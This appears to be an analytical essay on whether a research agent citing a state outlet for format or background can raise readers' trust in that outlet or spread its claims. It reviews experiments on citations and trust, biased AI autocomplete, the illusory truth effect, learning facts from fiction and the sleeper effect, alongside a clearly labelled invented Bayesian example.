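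Refusing to open the page avoids this problem, but critics of no-platforming point out that exclusion also sends a signal. Veber notes that flat-earthers treat their exclusion from scientific debate as a sign that they are right. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, argue that a university that excludes speakers gives people higher-order evidence against its own research, because its scholars hear less criticism and its decisions may look political. They consider the choice an epistemic dilemma in which neither side's reasons clearly outweigh the other's. Xin (2026), in *not up for debate?*, adds that exclusion may show people who trust universities that a view has little merit, while people who don't may distrust the university instead of the speaker.

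Levy acknowledges this risk in a reply to a reader of his essay, where he says that someone refused a platform can use the refusal as higher-order evidence for their views. But he points out that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just so they could say they took part. He regards the question of which risk is greater as partly empirical, and thinks the answer may differ from issue to issue.

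The objection has some force against research agents. If an agent refused to open state outlets, it could not report what they said, and readers who sympathise with those governments could reasonably call its briefs one-sided. The people choosing which outlets to block could also be politically biased. Peters and Nottelmann cite research on motivated cognition, the tendency to judge information more favourably when it supports one's politics, and argue that it makes people less reliable judges of the speakers they want to exclude.

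Other drawbacks of excluding speakers don't apply to excluding web pages. Peters and Nottelmann think that students benefit from meeting people who sincerely defend views the students reject. They describe an experiment in which 47 people discussed compensation for an accident victim. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts on both sides than those who faced an assigned devil's advocate, although the arguments were identical. But nobody argues with a page that the agent opened for its headings, so the reader wouldn't lose that benefit if the agent used the news agency's page instead.

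An agent can also avoid the dilemma by listing the outlet and explaining in a note what it used the outlet for. This keeps the record complete without giving readers a reason to trust the outlet more. Nobody has to decide whether the outlet is reliable, because the note only describes the agent's purpose. The note would not remove the outlet's influence on the rest of the brief.

### How large the error could be

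A numerical example shows how the agent's purpose affects the trust a source should gain. The inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning but don't estimate what happens to real readers.

A reader gives the state outlet a 0.20 chance of being reliable. The reader assumes that agents cite pages only as evidence, and that an agent considering the outlet's page would cite it with probability 0.6 if the outlet were reliable and 0.2 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. Writing *R* for "the outlet is reliable", Bayes' rule gives

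$$P(R \mid \text{cited}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.6}{0.20 \times 0.6 + 0.80 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.12}{0.28} \approx 0.43$$

One citation has more than doubled the reader's trust.

Now suppose that on half of the occasions when an agent considers the page, it wants only a format or an example. Its choice is then blind to reliability, and it cites the page with probability 0.4 either way. A reader who knows this, but can't tell which kind of citation the brief contains, should average the two cases. The probability of a citation becomes 0.5 if the outlet is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't:

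$$P(R \mid \text{cited}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.5}{0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.10}{0.34} \approx 0.29$$

If the label is "format only", both probabilities are 0.4, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's trust should stay at 0.20.

The error can then spread to claims that the agent never saw. Suppose the outlet reports the troop movements, and the reader initially gives this claim a 0.30 chance of being true. A reliable outlet would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. An unreliable outlet would assert it with probability 0.5 either way, so its word would be worthless. If the reader's trust in the outlet is *r*, the likelihood ratio of its report is

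$$LR = \frac{0.9r + 0.5(1-r)}{0.1r + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{0.5 + 0.4r}{0.5 - 0.4r}$$

If *r* is 0.20, the ratio is about 1.4 and belief in the claim should rise from 0.30 to 0.37. If *r* is 0.43, the ratio is about 2.0 and belief rises to 0.47, so the citation for format has added about ten percentage points to the reader's belief in a report about troops.

| What the reader assumes about the citation | Trust in the outlet | Belief in its new claim |
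|---|---|---|
| Agents cite pages only as evidence | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Half of the time, agents want only a format or example | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| The agent used this page for format only | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The reader in the middle row can't see the agent's purpose, so 0.29 is the right level of trust across many citations. But it is too high for an outlet that the agent used for its headings, and too low for one that the agent chose as evidence, for which the right level is 0.43. So when readers learn to discount unexplained citations, they place too little trust in the sources that agents relied on as evidence.

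Repeated citations can make the error much larger. If the reader sees the outlet cited in three briefs and treats each citation as a separate judgement that it is reliable, each one triples the odds. They rise from 1:4 to 27:4, which raises trust in the outlet from 0.20 to 0.87. If the agent was reusing the same convenient layout each time, trust should still be 0.20.

The effect also depends on how much the reader already trusts the outlet, so an unfamiliar outlet has far more to gain from a place in the list than a notorious one. A reader who knows it as a propaganda outlet might give it a 0.02 chance of being reliable. Even if this reader takes the citation as evidence, that chance rises only to about 0.06, and belief in the report about troops ends up at 0.32 instead of 0.31.

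## What citations do to a reader's trust

In the invented example, one citation more than doubled a reader's trust in the state outlet. Experiments with real readers have found much smaller effects, and nearly all of these experiments measured trust in the AI's answer, not in the outlets it cited.

A citation could change a reader's trust in the answer, the agent that wrote it or the cited outlet, and trust in one can change without the others. For example, a reader of the country brief might believe its growth figure because it links to the statistics office, but suspect that the agent is generally careless and have no opinion of the state outlet.

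Trust transfer happens when a visible link, such as a citation, leads people to extend their trust in one party to another. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that trust can move from the cited outlet to the answer. Credibility laundering requires trust to move the other way, from the answer or the assistant to the outlet.

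### Relevant, random and broken links

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got relevant links from a Google search for the answer's text, and the others got links the site picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

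Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the gain came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

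Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that relevant citations do. They did not test the 0.13 difference across all the answers, and it could easily be due to chance, since each of the two estimates behind it has a standard error of about 0.09. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes all the results look more precise than they are.

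Even the relevant links contributed nothing to the answers, because the site looked for them after GPT-4 had finished writing. The state outlet's entry in the country brief is similar if the agent took only the layout from it. In both cases, the reader gets a working link to a page on the right subject, but none of the facts came from that page.

The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. They trusted these answers less, but people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so the checking may not have lowered their trust. Participants who checked a random link did not trust later answers less. For the other 90% of answers, participants never saw which websites were cited, so they could not have come to trust those websites more because of the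 citations.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with reference links, and another saw the same text without them. The researchers measured trust by averaging seven-point ratings of accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

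Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Trust rose more among people without a college degree. The effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and the jobs that AI will replace.

In some answers, Li and Aral replaced a genuine link with a broken or irrelevant one. This changed trust by −0.02 points and sharing by −0.01, neither significantly. A bad link didn't lower trust even in the first answer people saw, where they spent the most time. But the researchers replaced only one link per answer, so the bad link usually had good ones beside it. The experiment therefore can't show that a list of entirely false references earns as much trust as a real one. It does fit the country brief, which cites one page that supports nothing among several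 that support its claims.

Another group saw the same text in the format of an ordinary Google result and learned that AI had not written it. They trusted it 0.04 points more than people who saw it as an AI answer, and were 0.14 points more willing to share it. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the difference in trust was no longer significant when they repeatedly reshuffled which people belonged to which group (p = 0.27). The difference in sharing was still significant (p = 0.02). People may be a little more reluctant to share AI answers, but this experiment provides little evidence that they trust them less.

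Highlighting doubtful statements in orange had the largest effect in the main comparison. It lowered trust by 0.16 points, even though some of the answers with orange highlights also had well-supported statements in green. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses, had no effect on average.

### Factual questions, opinions and known errors

Readers may care about sources only when they think a question has a right answer. Łajewska and Balog (*Trust Me on This*, 2026) showed crowd workers pairs of AI answers. One answer in each pair used passages that covered the question well, and the other used narrower passages or relied only on the model's training. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation added. In one version, the explanation listed supporting passages for the better answer and warned that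 the other had "no traceable origin".

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing explanations and in 165 afterwards. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links from individual statements to sources produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages produced 23, and notes on what each answer covered or missed produced 19. These numbers combine the effect of showing sources with the effect of a blunt warning about the other answer.

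In written comments, workers said that sources were often the deciding factor on factual questions, but they tended to dismiss sources on subjective ones. "Sources are not needed for subjective questions," one wrote. This contrast is plausible but preliminary, because it comes from the comments alone and only 21 people took part, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. If it is right, readers who regard the border dispute as a matter of opinion may not care where the brief got its account.

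The comments also suggest that specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate. An agent that borrows a vivid example from the state outlet could make its brief more convincing without citing the outlet.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people find out whether an answer is correct. They recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were correct and others contained errors, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. Below the answer, people saw source icons, a confidence rating in one of three designs, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

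People who saw only source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person). But they did not trust it significantly more than people who saw no indicator. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the differences between indicators disappeared, and trust was 1.94 standard deviations higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

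### How the results fit together

These experiments used different scales, so their effects are easier to compare in standard deviations. Both effects are small. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.16 standard deviations in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and links raised it by about 0.08 in Li and Aral's.

Warren and colleagues' result doesn't contradict them. Only about 1,000 of their participants saw either source icons alone or no indicator, which is too few to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably. The source icons also appeared in a screenshot, so participants couldn't open the sources.

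People probably treat citations as a quick sign of quality when they have little else to go on, which would explain all four sets of results. A citation matters less when they think a question has no right answer, and hardly at all once somebody tells them that the answer is wrong. Readers of a country brief are rarely told this. Before Warren and colleagues' participants learned which answers were wrong, they rated incorrect answers an average of 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and correct ones 3.78. Many evidently couldn't tell the difference, and a claim about a distant border dispute would be harder to judge than one about caring for a house plant.

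Readers could find errors by checking the sources themselves. In a separate survey of 1,000 US AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Actual checking may be much rarer. Ding and colleagues' participants looked at the links for fewer than one in ten answers, and Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

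Readers who check sources seem to benefit. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones.

### What a citation guarantees

A small rise in trust would be reasonable if a citation usually meant that the source supported the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Cited but Not Verified*, using research agents built on 14 language models and 130 research questions. Their software matched each claim in a report with its citation, fetched the cited page and recorded whether the link worked. An AI model then judged whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim.

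For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A citation was therefore a much better sign that a relevant page existed than that the page supported the claim.

Support also fell as the agents did more research. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a search, for two of the models:

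| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

More than 92% of links worked throughout, and more than 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. This matters for research agents because they make so many searches. A long report with dozens of working links may look better supported than a short answer with two links when its support is actually worse.

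The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, partly because the AI judge may have made mistakes, although the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences that had none, including some that the agent may not have meant it to cover. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. Both choices could make support look lower than it was. Newer models have replaced those in the audit and may do better.

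Even a perfect score would not show that a source is trustworthy. Suppose the state outlet falsely reports that the economy grew by 4%, and the brief repeats the figure with a link. The link works, the page is relevant and it supports the claim, so the citation passes all three tests. If the brief cites the page for a claim it doesn't support, the citation still passes the first two tests, which are the ones a reader in a hurry is most likely to apply.

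### Trust in the assistant

A citation can also make the assistant look more diligent. Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, and several took sources as a sign that the system had gathered evidence. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Eight people are too few to show how common this view is, but the interviews support the premise that readers think an agent chooses its sources with some care.

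Many people already trust AI assistants a great deal. A report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The more readers trust an assistant, the more of that trust can extend to the outlets it cites.

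An assistant might even gain trust by including unreliable sources. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues. The researchers built a chatbot, Infobot, that offered eight news articles on climate change, four with the mainstream scientific view and four with alternative views, including the claim that climate change is a hoax. Users picked headlines and read short summaries by the chatbot.

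The first study compared 93 US adults who had low general belief in conspiracy theories with 84 who had high belief. The second compared 35 people who had low belief in climate conspiracies with 23 who had high belief. In both studies, people with high belief trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use one again. Dubey and colleagues suspect that these participants thought the chatbot was fair because it put their views on an equal footing with mainstream science.

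The studies had no version of Infobot without the alternative articles, so they can't show that those articles caused the extra trust. People who believe in conspiracy theories might have liked any news chatbot better than the other participants did. The researchers measured trust in the chatbot, not in the outlets behind the articles. Dubey nevertheless warns that a balanced format, if "applied carelessly", could "end up legitimising misinformation". For that to happen, readers would have to extend some of their trust in the chatbot to the views it presented.

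### Trust in the cited outlet

The evidence on outlets is much more indirect. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) studied whether an AI's opinion of a news item changes what people think of it. In the study, 1,000 people each rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy. A second saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political bias of news coverage. A third saw the GroundNews labels reversed, and a fourth saw no labels.

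All three kinds of label, even the reversed ones, raised the average accuracy rating. This resembles the finding on random citations, since a label seemed to raise ratings whether or not it was right. Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings the most. ChatGPT's assessments increased people's willingness to share the headlines more than the GroundNews labels did, and their effect varied less with people's politics.

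People in the ChatGPT group gave much higher ratings to headlines that ChatGPT labeled accurate than to those it labeled inaccurate. Part of this gap probably comes from the headlines themselves, because ChatGPT may have labeled a headline accurate for the same reasons that people would have believed it without the label.

Hoq and colleagues tested whether an AI's verdict on a news item affects readers' belief in it. Applying their result to the country brief requires two assumptions that the experiment didn't test. The first is that readers treat a citation as a verdict, even though a citation doesn't state that the source is accurate. The second is that thinking better of one item makes readers think better of the outlet that published it.

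The BBC's direct questions about outlets concern cases where an assistant's mistakes harm them. The EBU and BBC cite research in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. In BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. Asked who should carry responsibility, 23% named news providers for content associated with their name, according to Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication. More people named AI providers (36%) or the government and regulators (31%).

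These answers suggest that an outlet's reputation can depend on what an assistant does with its name. However, the survey respondents were predicting how they would react, and none of them read a faulty summary and then rated the outlet. The BBC, which assistants often cite, also has an interest in the result.

The surveys also provide little evidence on whether outlets gain trust by being cited, since blaming a newspaper for an error is different from admiring it for appearing in a list of references. Readers may never look at the list unless an error gives them a reason to ask who made it. If so, outlets could lose trust through AI answers more easily than they gain it, which would hurt reliable newspapers and do little for the state outlet.

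A brief search found no experiment that measured trust in an outlet before and after an AI answer cited it, and none in which the answer used the outlet only as an example. Experiments on trust in the answers suggest that one such citation would have little effect, if any. Links changed trust in the answer by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and readers give the answer far more attention than they give an entry in its source list.

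That estimate could be too low when the outlet is obscure or cited repeatedly, both of which made the effect larger in the invented example. Each of the largest experiments took place in a single sitting, but someone who reads an agent's briefs every week could see the state outlet's name dozens of times a year.

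## How material not offered as evidence changes readers' beliefs

The borrowed paragraph on the border dispute could change what readers think about the country, even if being listed as a source does little for the state outlet's reputation. Nothing in the brief would lead them to doubt the paragraph. Nobody seems to have tested this with material a research agent took from a propaganda outlet. The closest AI experiments used writing assistants. Psychologists have also studied what people absorb from quizzes, short stories, distrusted sources and evidence that a judge tells them to ignore.

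### Biased autocomplete

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published two preregistered experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Participants wrote short essays on a social issue, and some saw autocomplete suggestions from an AI model that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically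 modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded the participants' opinions weeks earlier.

In the first experiment, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. In the second, people who saw suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the model's position, while the control group did not. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted, which is more surprising because people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the model more than most.

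Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in their views, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

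Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. Someone who reads a finished country brief is more like the people who read the list, so half a point is probably too high for them. That estimate may be closer for a user who rewrites the brief in a word processor while an AI model suggests sentences.

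The suggestions were arguments that a model wrote on the researchers' instructions, not text from a propaganda site. They argued for a conclusion, whereas the border paragraph only describes how a dispute began. The experiments show that people can absorb a position from text they didn't ask for and didn't use, but applying that finding to a borrowed background paragraph is an extrapolation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured opinions only in the short term.

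Four of the same researchers had worked on an earlier experiment of this kind, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In it, 1,506 US adults wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an AI assistant that argued either for or against social media. People with either assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue its side in their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

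Only 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's position said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. If readers of a brief behave similarly, those who already sympathise with the outlet's government will be the least likely to notice its slant.

### How suggestions steer what people write about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, to find out how autocomplete changes writers' beliefs. Suggestions often appeared while people were still thinking, and people then stopped looking for their own ideas and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".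 Another disliked the suggestions and argued against them, so the assistant still influenced which points the essay discussed.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. If people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high, and the odds that they covered it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

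Some of the influence may have run from the writers to the assistant. It continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". But the 2023 experiment assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with the favourable one, so the assistants must have caused at least part of that difference.

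Readers of the outlet's timeline could make the same mistake as the participant who accepted points because they "weren't wrong". They might check each entry and not think to ask about the missing February raid.

Individual words may also affect what readers believe. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people wrote about job candidates using autocomplete. When the suggestions were neutral or emphasised warmth, people offered a candidate called Jennifer a lower salary than John. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions called her analytical and confident. A colleague who builds on the country brief could similarly keep the outlet's word "recovered" and form a view of the dispute that fits it, though this is a guess, since the experiment was about hiring.

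### Repeated statements seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even in a setting that gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements, perhaps rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

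*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies exaggerate the effect, it estimates that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

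The effect varies a great deal with what happens when people first see the statement:

| At the first reading, people... | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| read passively | 0.47 |
| did a task unrelated to truth | 0.42 |
| judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 |
| saw no sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
| saw a sign that a statement was false | −0.18 |
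| had no general warning about false statements | 0.44 |
| had a general warning that some statements could be false | 0.34 |

The effect among people who judged truth at the start is too small to distinguish from zero. The negative figure means that people who had seen a sign that repeated statements were false rated them as less true than new ones. General warnings made no significant difference.

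For news headlines, the average effect of repetition was only 0.17, which means that a repeated headline would be rated as more accurate than a new one about 55% of the time. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports two experiments in which people first rated either how interesting or how truthful some headlines were. Repetition made headlines seem more accurate only to the people who had rated how interesting they were.

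If the agent copied only the length and tense of the outlet's headline, readers of the country brief never see the headline, so it can't affect them this way. It could affect them if the brief quotes it, "Army thwarts provocation in the east", to show how the outlet writes. A reader thinking about style is doing something like the unrelated task in these experiments. If the same claim appears in another article next month, it may seem slightly truer to that reader. The studies support this for headlines in general, but none of them quoted a headline as an example of style.

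The border paragraph could become familiar in the same way, and the agent's light rewording probably wouldn't prevent that. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating statements word for word and repeating their meaning in different words, although only 16 of their 366 estimates came from reworded statements.

This research is limited because nearly all the estimates come from people who rated familiar and new statements side by side. Only five come from experiments in which one group rated familiar statements and another rated new ones. Their average was 0.17, with a range of uncertainty that easily includes zero. The effect may therefore depend partly on the contrast between familiar and new statements, which would rarely be so clear to someone reading a brief at work.

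### Beliefs about things the text never mentions

Familiarity can make a statement feel true without changing what a person believes about the world. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) tested for a change in belief by asking people to judge statements that followed from, or conflicted with, ones they had seen earlier. For example, some participants read the false claim that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and later judged the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity alone should make the Columbia statement seem truer or have no effect, so if participants rated it as less true, they had probably drawn a conclusion from the false claim.

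Participants rated such statements as less true, on average, in all three preregistered experiments. In the second, the researchers told 286 people that some of the claims were true and some false, then asked them to rate how interesting the claims were. Seeing a claim shifted the odds of a "true" answer by about a third in the direction the claim implied, though the margin of error was wide. The effect was smaller in the third experiment, where the researchers reminded people at every step that the statements could be false.

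This result is especially relevant to the outlet's sentence saying that the army "recovered" the eastern province in 1974. The word implies that the country had controlled the province before, and a reader who absorbs that assumption may later find it harder to believe a historian who writes that it never had. Mikell and Powell used historical trivia, which few people have strong feelings about, so their result may not hold for a dispute that readers care about.

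### Facts that readers pick up from fiction

People learn facts from fiction even though they know that writers make things up. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments. Participants read short stories containing true and false claims about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. They used claims from the stories in their answers, including false ones. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect.

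The readers knew they were drawing on the stories. Yet reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

Something similar could happen with the border paragraph. A reader might remember the "recovery" of the province as common knowledge, and so see no reason to check it. But the experiments used stories, and it is unclear whether a brief would have a larger or smaller effect. Readers expect a brief to be factual, which should make them more willing to learn from it. However, Dreyer (2013), a post on a blog about the psychology of fiction, suggests that people stop reading critically when they read a story, and someone preparing for a meeting may read more critically.

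Knowing the subject may not help much. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) tested people before they read the stories and found that they picked up errors about facts they already knew as often as errors about facts they didn't, even for answers they had given with the highest confidence.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to stop students from repeating errors they had read in stories. Warning students that the stories contained mistakes made no difference, even when the stories were easier and should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. Asking them to check for an error after every sentence, which few readers of a country brief would do, did help. However, they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer.

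### Remembering a claim but not who made it

A reader who knows that a claim comes from a state outlet can discount it, but may stop doing so over time. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles and attributed each one to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, they attributed an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, articles attributed to trusted sources changed more students' minds. Weeks later the difference had gone, partly because students had moved towards the views in articles attributed to distrusted sources.

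A message that people have reason to doubt can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, explains that people still remember the claim but no longer connect it with the reason to doubt it. The study found that the warnings helped only briefly.

The sleeper effect requires readers to find the message convincing but also have a strong reason to discount it, because otherwise there is little lost persuasion to recover. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion rose more when people learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers an explanation for why timing could matter. People who learn about a source's credibility first can take it into account as they work out what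 happened. If they learn about it later, they store it as a separate memory, and its influence on their judgement fades.

These conditions affect the headline and the border paragraph differently. If the brief quotes the headline and names the outlet, a reader may distrust the claim at first but weeks later remember only that the army thwarted something. The border paragraph has no attribution to prompt distrust, so a reader may believe it from the start. Naming the outlet would help at the time of reading, but a source list at the end of a brief puts the reason for doubt after the message, and that order seems to make the later rise in persuasion larger.

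### Evidence that jurors should ignore

When a judge admits evidence for only one purpose, the court relies on jurors not to use it for any other. Researchers have tested a stricter instruction on mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict. Some of them encounter evidence that the judge then tells them to disregard entirely.

In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 48 studies of inadmissible evidence, with 8,474 participants. Whether it favoured the prosecution or the defence, inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, note that appeals courts still treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard.

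The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* describes an experiment in which 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence of guilt did not significantly change the conviction rate, but inadmissible evidence of innocence lowered it. The judge's emphasis on either the defendant's rights or an accurate verdict had no effect.

The reason for excluding evidence also seems to matter. In a 1997 experiment, mock jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when the judge said it was unreliable, but not when the judge excluded it on a legal technicality. They were apparently reluctant to ignore evidence they thought was true.

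In the country brief, labelling the border paragraph "for background only" would be like excluding evidence on a legal technicality. The label would show readers how to use the paragraph but give them no reason to think it false. A note that the paragraph comes from one side's state outlet would give them a reason. The comparison is loose because readers, unlike jurors, have no duty to follow the instructions they are given.

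### Why some warnings fail

General warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, in the studies of fiction and, on average, in the research on repetition. People were told that an assistant was biased, or that some of the statements or stories contained errors, but not which parts to distrust. Signs that a particular statement was false, and checks after every sentence, worked much better.

*Debriefing works* reports another successful correction. The researchers showed people fabricated news stories, then told them the stories were false. When the researchers later recontacted about 1,500 of these people, the average truthfulness rating of the false stories had fallen from 28.9 to 20.6. People also rated the stories they had seen before as less true than fabricated stories that were new to them, the opposite of the illusory truth effect. The study also shows that belief in a discredited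 claim does not always recover with time.

A label that identifies only the type of source may be too vague to change how true readers think a statement is. In an experiment in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, labels identified some statements as advertising and attributed others to scientific studies. The labels had no significant effect on later truth ratings. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found that people did not rate statements from fake news sources as less true than statements with no source, even though they rated those sources low in credibility when asked directly.

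These two results seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, in which cues about a source's reliability reversed the effect of repetition. But some of those cues were absolute, as when participants learned that every statement in a woman's voice was false. A label such as "advertising" or "state media" leaves open whether any particular claim is true. So readers who see that the border paragraph came from a state outlet may still not know whether to accept the word "recovered". A note that historians dispute who held the province before 1974 would probably help them more. No experiment has compared these two notes, and the evidence for the general pattern comes from separate studies with different materials.

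### Whether one short exposure matters

These effects may seem too weak to worry about. A reader spends perhaps twenty seconds on the border paragraph, once, and reads dozens of other things that day. Repetition makes headlines only slightly more believable on average, and it has no effect until the reader sees the claim again. The largest effects in the AI experiments were in people who spent minutes writing about a single issue while the assistant kept interrupting them. Most readers of the brief will also have no decision to make about the province.

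This objection is largely right for a single reader. The usual reply is that small effects add up over many people. The effect in the 2023 experiment was 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call small, but the share of people who thought social media was good for society rose by ten percentage points. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

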